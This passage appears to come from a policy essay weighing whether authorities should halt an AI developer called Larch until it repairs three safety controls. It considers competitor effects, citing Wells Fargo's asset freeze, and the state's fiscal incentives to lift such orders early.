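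The other objection is that a long halt helps competitors, including careless ones. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* reports that the bank's peers increased their assets by 18.5% to 141.8% from the end of 2017 to early 2025, while Wells Fargo's assets barely changed. Those rivals were also under American banking supervision, but if Larch's customers moved to a developer that never tested for biological misuse, the halt could increase the danger to the public.

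This is a serious argument against a broad or indefinite halt. It is less persuasive against a limit that lets Larch sell its existing models and ends when three controls work, because Larch can end the limit sooner by repairing them. If it has the power, the authority can also ask rivals for evidence of the same controls, so that customers have no careless developer to move to. It can't do this for a developer in a country beyond its reach, and how much that matters depends on how close such a developer is to matching Larch's models.

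Authorities may also be reluctant to keep a costly order in force. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a report cited by the Los Angeles Times, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A developer that expects the state to lift an order early has little reason to hurry its repairs. A narrow limit that the state will keep for two years may therefore achieve more than a total ban lifted after two months.
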